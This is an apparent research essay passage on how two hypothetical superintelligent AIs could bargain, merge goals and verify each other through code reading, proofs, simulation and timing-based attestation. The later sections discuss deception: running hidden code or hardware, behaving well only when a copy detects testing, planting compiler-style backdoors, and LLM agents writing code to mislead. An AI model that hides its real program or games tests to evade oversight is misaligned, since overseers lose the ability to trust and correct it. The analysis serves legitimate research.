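If California isn't an option, the couple choose Boston. If there is an 80% chance that the California offer comes through, they plan on Atlanta as the fallback, because he is already likely to get what he wants. When the offer falls through, they have to stick to Atlanta. If they recalculated at that point, they would switch to Boston, and she would have got nothing in return for accepting the California plan. So a geometric successor needs to be able to keep to a plan after learning the outcome of a chance event.

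One objection is that if he could pay her enough to make up for living in Boston, both might prefer that to Atlanta. Garrabrant's case assumes that no such payment is possible. Another objection is that multiplying utilities is a rule for sharing and shouldn't be called a preference. P and S don't need to settle what to call it, as long as the rule gives them a successor they both accept.

The rule also needs an agreed zero point for each party's utilities. Doubling all of S's utilities doesn't change which plan has the highest product, but adding 1 to all of them does. S would then seem to be doing well even with no staples, and the successor would make only paperclips.

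Multiplying differs less from using weighted sums than it seems to. Critch shows that if the successor may use a lottery at the start, every efficient plan maximizes some weighted sum of what the parties expect. For linear goals, the 60–40 split ties with other plans under equal weights, and the product selects it from among them. If P and S could foresee every situation, they could write one complete plan, and a weighted sum with a suitable tie-breaking rule would be enough.

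The parties are more likely to overlook something. Suppose they expect two kinds of ore and choose 60–40 weights, which would give each of them 0.75. If all the ore turns out to be the same, the successor makes only paperclips and S gets nothing. A geometric successor would make a 60–40 mix. I think the best argument for multiplying is that it protects each party in situations that neither thought to bargain over.

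### AIs without explicit utility functions

All of these rules start from utilities, which a neural network may not represent explicitly. Dai proposed averaging the scores that each network gives to outcomes. But a network can rank every outcome correctly and still produce scores that are useless for averaging. Replacing each score with its square root preserves the ranking, but it would change the successor's plan from all paperclips to a 69–31 split. The networks could also use different scales. If P's scores ran from 0 to 1 and S's from 0 to 1,000, an equal average would almost entirely reflect S's goals.

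P and S would therefore have to find out which gambles each network would accept. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the standard method. Someone who likes bananas best and coconuts least is offered a choice between a strawberry and a gamble that yields either a banana or a coconut. The strawberry's utility is the probability of a banana at which they would consider the two options equally good. P and S could ask each other thousands of such questions without examining the inside of either network, though each would have a motive to lie.

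An AI's choices might not fit any utility function. It might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or choose differently when the same gamble is described in other words. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Critch's applies to such an AI. Its rival would have to decide which of the inconsistent choices to count, or have the successor enforce a division of resources instead of blending the two AIs' goals.

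### What would settle the question

The mathematics shows that an efficient successor exists for two expected-utility maximizers, even if they disagree about the facts, but not that real AIs could build one that both would accept. Researchers could test this on a small scale by training two models to pursue different goals and inferring each model's utilities from its choices between gambles. They could build a successor using half of those choices, then check whether both models still preferred it to a partition in situations from the other half. The frozen-lake experiment didn't test this because its designers wrote the goals and beliefs themselves.

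It would also help to measure how an AI values very large amounts of what it wants, since weighted sums work well for goals with strongly diminishing returns and badly for linear ones. Researchers could also test whether two AIs with different training make the same forecasts when they see the same evidence. If they do, the weights would hardly change and the loser's temptation to break the deal would mostly disappear.

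## How the shares or weights would be set

Any deal that gives P between 48% and 68% of the stock is better than war for both AIs, so they need a way to choose among these deals. Alexander and Slepnev would divide the stock in proportion to each side's chance of victory, which gives P 60%. Economists more often start from what each side gains compared with having no deal, and have several competing rules for sharing those gains.

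If P and S merge, the same rules can set the odds of the coin flip that chooses the successor's goals, as Slepnev suggested.

### Nash's rule

Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If P gets a share *x*, it gains *x* − 0.48 and S gains 0.68 − *x*. The product is highest when the two gains are equal, at *x* = 0.58, so each AI ends up 0.10 better off than in a war.

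Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- Measuring either party's utility on a different scale doesn't change the deal.
- If some of the deals that the parties weren't going to choose become unavailable, they still make the same choice.

P and S need only the first three. If each AI assigns war a value of zero, each can gain between 0 and 0.20, and whatever one gains, the other gives up. Their positions are then identical, so they should gain equally.

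Nash's rule and division by the odds give similar shares here because war would destroy only a fifth of the stock. If P wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d*, Nash's rule gives P a share of *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*/2. If P had a 90% chance of winning a war that destroyed half the stock, it would get 70% under Nash's rule and 90% under division by the odds. If war would destroy everything, Nash's rule gives each AI half, whatever its chance of winning.

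P could argue that its strength entitles it to more than half of the gains from peace. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a weighted version of Nash's rule that drops the second condition and gives each side's gain an exponent representing that side's bargaining power. With exponents of 0.6 for P and 0.4 for the other side, P gets exactly 60%. Division by the odds therefore counts P's strength twice, once in what P expects from war and again in its share of what peace saves.

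### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The fourth condition is the most disputed. Nash thought that two rational parties who considered a bargain fair should be willing to rule out deals they wouldn't choose anyway. But a party can use such deals as bargaining chips, offering to give up its extreme demands if the other side does the same.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different conditions, which lead to a different rule. Each party's best result is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. The rule moves both parties the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to their best results. P's best result is 0.68 and S's is 0.52. Both can get halfway there, so P again gets 0.58.

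Now suppose that P can't use more than 60% of the stock. The most P can gain falls from 0.20 to 0.12, while S can still gain 0.20. Nash's rule still gives P 58% of the stock. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 62.5% of its possible gain, so P gets 55.5% of the stock.

In place of Nash's fourth condition, Kalai and Smorodinsky require that new options never harm a party as long as the other party's best possible result stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose war would leave both AIs with nothing, and they can fill the universe with bent wire, which is worth 0.75 to each. Both rules choose the wire. The AIs then discover another shape, worth 1 to P and 0.70 to S. Nash's rule now chooses the new shape because the product of the two values is higher, so S falls to 0.70. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, 77% of the metal becomes the new shape and the rest becomes staples,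 which is worth 0.77 to both.

### Why caution loses

Suppose again that war would leave both with nothing. P's utility is linear in its share of the stock, but S's is the square root of its share, so S is risk averse. Nash's rule maximizes *x*√(1 − *x*), where *x* is P's share, and gives P two-thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives P about 62%. If S's utility were linear too, both rules would give each AI half.

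Suppose P demands 60% and S proposes an even split. P would accept a risk of war of up to about 17% to get 0.6 instead of 0.5. S would accept only about 11%, because holding out would raise its utility from 0.63 to just 0.71. S therefore gives way first. Kıbrıs works through the same numbers for a country negotiating tariffs with the European Union, and reports that under both rules a party always does better when its opponent becomes more risk averse. An aligned AI that shared most people's caution would have this disadvantage against a paperclip maker with linear goals.

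An exception arises when the deal itself is a gamble. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than having no deal. A more cautious party then needs better terms to make the risk worthwhile. If P and S were bargaining over a lottery for the whole universe, S's caution could therefore help S.

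S also has a reason to hide its caution. Kıbrıs describes a result by Crawford and Varian that under Nash's rule, each party does best by claiming to be as indifferent to risk as it plausibly can. When two parties divide a single good, both make this claim, so they split it equally. S would then get half the stock instead of a third, provided P couldn't find out what S really wanted.

### Why no rule is forced on them

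A third rule gives both parties equal gains in utility. It works only if they have a common unit of utility, which P and S don't. In the table, P has a 60% chance of winning a war, both AIs' utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, and the rule gives P 58%. If S's utility were scaled from 0 to 2 instead, the rule would give P 61.3%, even though neither AI's goals would have changed.

| Rule | P's share if both goals are linear and war destroys 20% | If S is risk averse and war destroys 20% | If S is risk averse and war leaves nothing |
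|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 58% | 69.5% | 66.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 58% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Equal gains | 58% | 68.4% | 61.8% |
| Chance of victory | 60% | 60% | 60% |

P would argue for division by the odds in the first case and for Nash's rule in the other two, and S would argue for the reverse. Nalebuff (2019) saw this happen when he negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split a $5 million saving. He writes that when two ways of looking at a deal lead to different results, each side picks the one that favors it.

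Kıbrıs describes a contest, devised by van Damme, that could settle such an argument. Each party names a rule. If the rules give different results, deals that give either party more than its own rule gave it are removed, and both rules are applied again to the deals that remain. Suppose that, in the last column, P names Nash's rule and S names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. After the first round of removals, Nash's rule still gives P 66.7%, because removing deals it wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its result. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives P 64.4%, and this figure keeps rising toward 66.7% with each round. S gains nothing by naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so both might as well name Nash's. But S can foresee this result and refuse to enter the contest.

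Ordinary haggling can also lead to Nash's split. Suppose P and S take turns making offers, their goals are linear, and each refusal shrinks the gains from peace by 10%. Whoever goes first can claim 1/1.9, or about 53%, of the gains. P therefore gets 58.5% if it makes the first offer and 57.5% if S does. Both figures approach Nash's 58% as the loss from each refusal shrinks to zero. This is perhaps the best reason to expect Nash's rule, but it assumes that both AIs are equally patient and that neither can make a final offer and walk away.

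### Paying for destructive power

When both goals are linear, Nash's rule gives P

(1 + *a* − *b*)/2,

where *a* is what P expects from war and *b* is what S expects. P can therefore get a better deal by making war worse for S, even if this does nothing to improve P's own prospects.

Slepnev accepted this consequence in the discussion of his 2017 post, where he wrote that if a paperclip maker had a button that could destroy half of its rival's utility, the merged AI would give paperclips more weight. If P had a device that would halve whatever S kept after a war, *b* would fall from 0.32 to 0.16 and P's share would rise from 58% to 66% without P ever having to use the device.

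One reader objected that this would start an arms race. Suppose either AI can build such a device, using metal worth 5% of the stock from its own share:

| | Worth to P | Worth to S |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds one | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Only P builds one | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Only S builds one | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Both build one | 0.49 | 0.41 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both build the device and both end up worse off. Slepnev replied that they wouldn't need to build anything, because they could work out how the race would end and bargain from that outcome. In this example, they could agree on 54–46 and save the metal. But that works only once they have met, so an AI that expects to meet a rival has a reason to build the device beforehand.

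The same problem affects a more general rule, Kalai and Kalai's (2011) cooperative–competitive (CoCo) value, which applies when the players can pay each other. The players choose whatever produces the largest total, then set the payments by imagining a contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. The pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that this encourages players to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. If a player gains access to an action that it doesn't care about but that its opponent would pay $1,000 to prevent, it can demand $500 for not using it.

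### Bargaining or extortion?

Slepnev has called the difference between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem. Ignoring force altogether won't work. Suppose P currently holds 30% of the stock and S holds the rest. If they bargained only from what they already held, P would keep 30%, which is less than the 48% it expects from attacking. They also can't rule out every threat of harm, because that would rule out an owner's threat to fight off a burglar.

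The philosopher David Gauthier thought fair bargaining should start from a state of nature like John Locke's, in which people don't improve their own position by making others worse off. Koons (1994) criticized this starting point and argued that defining fairness is essentially a coordination problem. If so, the parties need a starting point that each expects the other to use, which may not be the one that seems most just.

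Diffractor proposes counting only what each side would want to do if the talks failed. If using the device to destroy S's factories would waste metal that P could have taken for itself, P wouldn't use it, and S can ignore it. If destroying the factories would help P win, the device counts as ordinary military strength. Formally, the fallback is a pair of plans, each the best response to the other, and the parties split what they gain over that fallback by agreeing.

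Diffractor admits two big problems. There are usually many such pairs of plans, with no rule for choosing one, and it's unclear how to apply the idea to more than two parties. A reader added that an AI can choose its whole policy in advance, so if P has already bound itself to use the device whenever talks fail, P really would use it.

Diffractor later worked out a rule under which merely owning such a button makes no difference. The rule averages two imaginary negotiations, in each of which a different AI moves first and offers the other just enough to get it to agree. P can still gain from a device that fires automatically when S refuses P's terms. But that gain depends on what the threat could win for P, not on how much it would hurt S, so P has no incentive to make its threats more horrible. The rule can also pick out several deals, so the parties might still disagree about which one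 to choose.

Some theorists see nothing to fix in rules that reward threats. They argue that people dislike such rules partly out of empathy, which belongs in the utility functions, and partly because they already live under agreements they don't want to reopen. That may explain the dislike, but it doesn't remove the waste shown in the table. The proposals so far have made some kinds of threat unprofitable, but they haven't drawn a general line between extortion and bargaining.

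### Three or more AIs

With a third AI, two can gang up on one. *Freaky unfairness*, a 2011 forum post by benelliott, illustrates this with a game. Three players each nominate someone, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. If they agree to share the money equally, each gets $100. But any two can cut out the third and take $150 each. The excluded player can then offer one of them $160 and keep $140, and the player newly left out can make a better offer still.

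No division of the money ends this. A stable division would have to give every pair at least $300, so the three pairs' totals would add up to at least $900. But each player belongs to two pairs, so the totals always add up to twice the $300 being divided, which is $600.

The post corrected *Freaky Fairness* (Slepnev, 2009), which describes a program for AIs that can read each other's code. The program works out what each group of players could guarantee itself, then pays each player its Shapley value, the average amount it adds when the players join in a random order. If any player runs a different program, the others limit its winnings as much as they can. This deters a single cheat, but two cheats in the nomination game can still take the whole $300. Slepnev accepted the correction. He had also found that two reasonable ways to measure what a group can guarantee sometimes give slightly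 different divisions.

Suppose three AIs have 45%, 35% and 20% of the hardware, and any two can certainly defeat the third. Each has a Shapley value of one-third, because the smallest AI is just as useful for completing a winning pair as the largest. If attacking the third AI would destroy a fifth of all the hardware, a pair could still take 80%, so under any division some pair could get more by attacking. If it would destroy at least a third, a pair could take no more than the two-thirds it would get from an equal division, so no pair would gain by attacking.

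If the two larger AIs destroyed the smallest, the AI with 35% would be left alone with a stronger rival. Unless their alliance were binding, it might do better to keep the smallest AI alive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see some hope that humanity might influence superintelligences by joining coalitions, as small states can influence larger ones through alliances. This might work if there were many superintelligences, even if most were misaligned. But humans would need something to contribute, and a partner that can win without them can drop them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humans could become civilian casualties if the AIs kept fighting.

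### Dai's random dictator

In 2010, Dai suggested a way to avoid bargaining from threats when programming an AI to represent a group of people whose utilities have no common unit. He proposed building one AI for each person, with that person's utility function, and announcing that a random draw at a set time would pick one of the AIs to take over the universe. Until then, the AIs could negotiate, with help enforcing whatever they agreed.

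The lottery replaces war as the disagreement point. With linear goals and equal chances, the lottery is worth 0.5 each to P and S, and no split of the stock is better for both. If they could both make a wire worth 0.8 to each, they would agree to make it before the draw. If both had square-root goals, they would agree to divide the stock equally, which is worth 0.71 to each.

Readers objected that someone who wanted 6 units of a good could program an AI to want 12, then have it come down to 6 in return for concessions on something else. They also objected that powerful people would refuse to give up their advantages for an equal chance. Dai answered that the draw could use unequal chances if equal ones were impractical, but then the parties would have to bargain over the chances. P would accept an even lottery if the alternative were the usual war, worth 0.48 to it, though it would prefer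 the 0.58 from the Nash solution. If P's chance of victory rose to 90%, war would be worth 0.72 to it and it would refuse the lottery.

An AI could also threaten to do something terrible if it won the draw. Dai proposed putting a floor under each AI's utility function, so that no outcome counted as worse than the lottery and such threats had no effect. But the AIs would also stop caring about real disasters. An AI with this floor would accept a 1% chance of a small improvement and a 99% chance of catastrophe, because it would count the catastrophe as no loss.

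Dai's scheme also relies on a supervisor that keeps the AIs from seizing power before the draw. The designers of a group's AIs could provide one, but P and S would have to build it themselves and agree on the chances first.

### What would settle the choice

The choice of rule matters less than the starting point. In the base example, switching from Nash's rule to division by the odds moves P's share by two percentage points, while a single threatening device moves it by eight. The first question is therefore whether superintelligences could commit to ignoring such devices, and whether a rival would believe that commitment before deciding whether to build a device.

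If many AIs dealt with each other repeatedly, the bargaining rule they settled on might depend on their means of imposing deals on each other. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies economies in which people can sometimes impose a deal that breaks the accepted norm, but lose something by doing so. Depending on the technology for imposing deals, the norm that is easiest to sustain may be Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money. Nobody knows what technology superintelligences would have for this. Two AIs that met only once would have no established norm, and if they followed different rules, their demands could be incompatible.

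Researchers could get some evidence from present systems by giving AI agents from different developers conflicting goals, letting them buy threatening devices before they bargain, and varying how much harm the devices would do. If the agents stopped buying devices once their opponents could commit to ignoring them, that would support the threat-resistant rules. If separately trained agents kept settling near the same split, and the split moved as Nash's formula predicts when the researchers changed the losses from war, a shared rule would look more likely.

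## Whether one AI can verify another by reading its code

Either AI could break an agreement to split the stock. Suppose P promises S 40% of it if S first gives up its weapons. Once S is unarmed, P could take everything, so S has no reason to disarm unless it can tell whether P will keep its promise.

People sometimes keep promises even when they have nothing more to gain. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same trait. They think people have it because a distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when a good reputation would benefit them. An AI without a sense of honor would keep its word only if the other side could tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers and refused to deal with the breakers. Yudkowsky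 and Soares compare such an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else.

S's inspection can deter cheating without being perfect. If P intends to keep the deal, it gets 0.60. If it intends to cheat and S finds out, they fight, which is worth 0.48 to P. If S doesn't find out, P gets the whole stock. When S catches cheating with probability *q*, cheating is worth 0.48*q* + (1 − *q*) to P, so P does better by being honest once *q* is above about 77%. If S also wrongly accused an honest P 10% of the time, it would have to catch cheating at least 79% of the time.

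Yudkowsky and Soares expect two superintelligences to be able to read each other this well, though they think humans couldn't read a superintelligence. The best evidence that such deals are possible comes from mathematics about much simpler programs.

### Programs that cooperate with copies

The standard test is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players face only once, so neither can retaliate later. With the numbers that Oesterheld uses, a player's payoffs are:

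| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

As usual in this game, both defect, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. He described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is an exact copy of its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If only one does, it defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

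The weakness of this program is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, point out that two researchers had already invented it in the 1980s, one writing it in BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula. The two versions follow the same rule but would defect against each other because their text differs. P and S could agree on one text beforehand, but two AIs that couldn't talk first would almost certainly submit different programs.

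Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can enforce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. P and S can therefore enforce a deal by reading each other's code, but this doesn't help them choose between 50–50 and 60–40.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would predict what its opponent will do. It could run the opponent's code to find out, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another simulation inside it, and neither program ever finishes.

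LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that will defect.

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that they cooperate. His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself.

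FairBots meet this condition. If there were a proof that both would cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The argument that such a proof must exist uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof that both programs will cooperate.
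2. If there is a proof that both will cooperate, both find it and do so.
3. So if L has a proof, both programs will cooperate. This conclusion is L itself, which means that steps 1 and 2 have proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, step 3 shows that both programs will cooperate. This is the proof they were looking for.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, as long as the proof systems have enough in common. The original version needed unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) removed that requirement by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

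FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn it 4 points, one more than cooperating. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An AI that cooperated unconditionally would therefore get nothing from a rival that followed PrudentBot's rule.

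### Simulating the opponent

Proofs may not be available if the opponent is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to the idea of running the opponent's code and gives a way to make the run finish. With a small fixed probability, Oesterheld's program cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies what that program does.

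Suppose the fixed probability is 5% and two of these programs meet. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, but each program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The chain averages 20 programs and has less than a 1% chance of passing 100. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so does each earlier program, back to the first.

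A player who defects against this program gets 4 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates blindly and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.15. Cooperating would have given the player 3. Even if the program cooperated blindly with a fixed probability of two-thirds, the player would gain nothing by defecting.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If each program has a 5% chance of stopping instead of simulating the others, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the tenth level has about 600. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which sets in advance how deep the simulations go. Simulating programs can then enforce almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, though without the shared list they can't enforce some of those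 outcomes.

P and S could usually still cooperate if they chose different kinds of program. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved this for every pair of programs in the table except pairs that include the exact-copy program.

| Program | When it cooperates | Which of the others it cooperates with |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | The opponent's code is identical to its own | None |
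| FairBot | It can prove that the opponent will cooperate | PrudentBot, simulating program |
| PrudentBot | It can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a constant defector | FairBot, simulating program |
| Simulating program | 5% of the time without looking, otherwise when the simulated opponent cooperates | FairBot, PrudentBot |

PrudentBot needs a small change to appear in this table. The simulating program cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time, so PrudentBot has to accept a proof that it defects with 95% probability instead of a proof that it always defects.

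### Trusting programs that defect

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compared two programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. The suspicious program, a FairBot with this limit, defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

If the limit is high enough, two suspicious programs cooperate and two trusting programs defect. Löb's theorem explains both results. Finding a proof that the trusting programs will defect would make them defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Critch and his coauthors asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two suspicious programs would do, and around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and both would defect.

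The limit on proof length also matters. With a limit of ten characters, a trusting program can't write out a proof that a constant defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for that proof.

Critch and colleagues couldn't prove what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026) for a proof system that treats "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. Swapping the two actions throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the programs must choose opposite actions. Since the suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, it defects and the trusting program cooperates.

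They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper. It describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and states that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. In fact, the program defects against everyone, given a high enough limit. Any proof that it will defect shows that the "if" part is false, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. A proof of its own defection therefore satisfies its condition for defecting, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

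Two AIs that could see each other's code perfectly, and that both wanted peace, might still fight because of what each did when it failed to find a proof. They could probably avoid this by working out a design's outcome before adopting it. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof behind the 2026 results. But some pairings remain unsolved, because a proof that a search failed might have to be longer than the search itself allowed.

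### When the code on show isn't the code in use

All these results assume that each program sees the other's real code. But as Dai pointed out, P could show S one program while running another.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the possible outcomes are the same as if neither could read the other's code, so both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

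They also simulated cases in between, using eight programs that each receive partial information about which of the eight they are facing. Transparency runs from 0, where the information rules nothing out, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. A program cooperates only if it assigns enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with, and its caution is the minimum probability it requires. At a caution of 0.8, with information based on the opponents' behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 at a caution of 0.5, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

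These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the unsolved proof lengths. If that assumption is wrong, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. A real rival could also be running a program that nobody has listed. Still, the simulations suggest that partial verification could be enough for an AI willing to take some risk.

Reading the code on one machine also reveals nothing about the others. Suppose P has 60 units of hardware, S has 40, and P is hiding another 5. If each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the total hardware, the hidden units raise P's chance only from 60% to 62%. But if both sides then scrap 95% of their declared hardware, P has 8 units, including the hidden 5, and S has 2, so P's chance rises to 80%. Hidden hardware and stored copies therefore become more dangerous as disarmament proceeds.

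### Questions that no program can answer

Even with the real code, S has no method that works for every program. Suppose S had a checker that could read any program and correctly predict whether that program would keep a treaty. P could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

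This is a limited obstacle because S doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can refuse to deal until P adopts one that is simple enough to check, and P loses by refusing because it wants the deal too. Critch and colleagues note that their suspicious program creates this incentive, since it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify within its limit.

Neural networks are a more serious problem because their code isn't written to be read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's parameters as a huge, unstructured list of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Many different lists can also produce the same behavior. Cooper and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove much about a network's output.

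S could run a copy of P instead, but it would have to keep the copy from noticing. The simulating programs manage this because the simulated program receives the same kinds of input as the real one. A superintelligence would have far more evidence about whether it was being simulated, and S might have to simulate everything P could observe, including S itself. If the copy could tell it was being tested, it could behave well in the test, and P could still cheat in reality. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing in general, which leaves a player free to do anything in situations the tests don't cover.

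S also has to answer a much bigger question than any in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each program chooses once between two actions. A treaty has to hold in situations that neither AI has foreseen, and after both have become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no theorem that could be proved about an AI in an unknown environment and would also guarantee a good result for everyone. A treaty could require less, for example only that P's ships never cross a border. P and S might be able to check that rule, but it would protect S only from the attacks they had thought to rule out.

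### Building a machine together

P and S could build a new machine together instead of trying to verify what an old one is running. Slepnev's four-step merger takes this approach, and Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest it. Each side would see every part go in, but one could still plant a flaw that the other missed.

In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the programmer Ken Thompson explained how well such a flaw can hide. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions for a machine. Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a back door to a login program, and added the same trick to every new version of the compiler. Anyone who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong.

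P and S could defend against this by each translating the agreed code with its own tools under the same exact rules and comparing the results bit by bit. A back door in P's tools would show up as a difference. If the successor were a neural network, each side could repeat the training separately and compare the resulting weights. This would expose tampering with the training process but not a flaw that P had hidden in the training data they agreed to use.

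To check the hardware, they could make more chips than they needed and destroy some to inspect them. If S inspected 300 chips chosen at random, it would have about a 95% chance of finding a bad one if P had tampered with 1% of them, but would almost certainly miss a single bad chip in a million. So the successor would have to be able to lose any chip or small group of chips without harm.

### Timing a machine's answers

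Once the machine is running, S can check that nobody has replaced its program. Computer security researchers have developed a timing-based method for this called software-based attestation.

Suppose the agreed program fills half of the machine's memory. S fills the rest with random data, so there is no room for anything else. S then sends a random number and asks the machine to combine the contents of many memory locations into one short answer. The number determines which locations to use and in what order. S has the same data, so it can compute the right answer.

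If P had overwritten 1% of the memory with a secret program, a check that read 1,000 random locations would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all the changes. P could keep the overwritten data somewhere else and look it up when needed, but that takes extra time. If an honest machine answers in 10 seconds and a dishonest one needs 10.5, S can reject any answer that takes longer than 10.2 seconds.

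A machine 5% faster than P had declared could hide the delay. P could also have a more powerful computer nearby work out the answers. S can rule out a distant helper by demanding a very quick reply, because signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply can be at most one millisecond late, the helper has to be within 150 kilometers, since the signal must travel there and back. Distances between stars would make inspection much harder.

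S therefore has to know what hardware it is timing and search the surrounding area. Timing works best on a machine that P and S built together in a place they both control, and it can't detect a secret machine elsewhere. It also shows only that the agreed program is running, so a machine whose program was flawed from the start would pass every check.

### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read code without proving anything about it, so they are a practical but less certain way to play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

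To keep the models from relying on helpful names and comments, the researchers removed the comments, disguised the program names, and in a harder version replaced every name with a random string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88.0% of the programs with disguised names and 84.2% of those with random strings for names. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness.

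An accuracy of 88% isn't directly comparable to the 77% that would keep P honest, because accuracy depends on false alarms as well as missed defectors. The programs also weren't designed to fool the models reading them. But o4-mini is far behind current models, so today's best would probably do better at the same task.

In a second experiment, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the 10 runs had 10 stages, and at each stage an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one to play 10 rounds. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some only to maximize their score. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game where two players collect colored coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking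 the wrong color.

The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead their opponents, but they did not do much better than the agents they faced. All three types scored best against cooperative agents, which the others exploited only moderately. After the first stage, the programs did less and less direct reading of their opponents' code. The agents came to rely instead on adapting between stages, and only 9.9% of their later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

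Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximized their scores took over. So readable code doesn't reliably favor honest agents, even in an experiment where nobody could lie about which program was running. The results concern short Python programs that the models wrote, whereas S would need to understand the mind that writes the programs.

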